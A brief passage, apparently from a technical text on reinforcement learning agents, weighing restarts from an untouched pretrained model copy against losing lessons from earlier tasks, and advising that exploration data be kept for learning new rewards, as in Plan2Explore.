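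An untouched copy of the pretrained model takes up about a gigabyte in the example above, and the agent can start every new task from it. But the agent then loses what it learned on earlier tasks, so it has to correct the error about tiles each time. The designer should also keep the exploration data where possible, because an agent needs it to learn a new reward from old experience, as Plan2Explore does.
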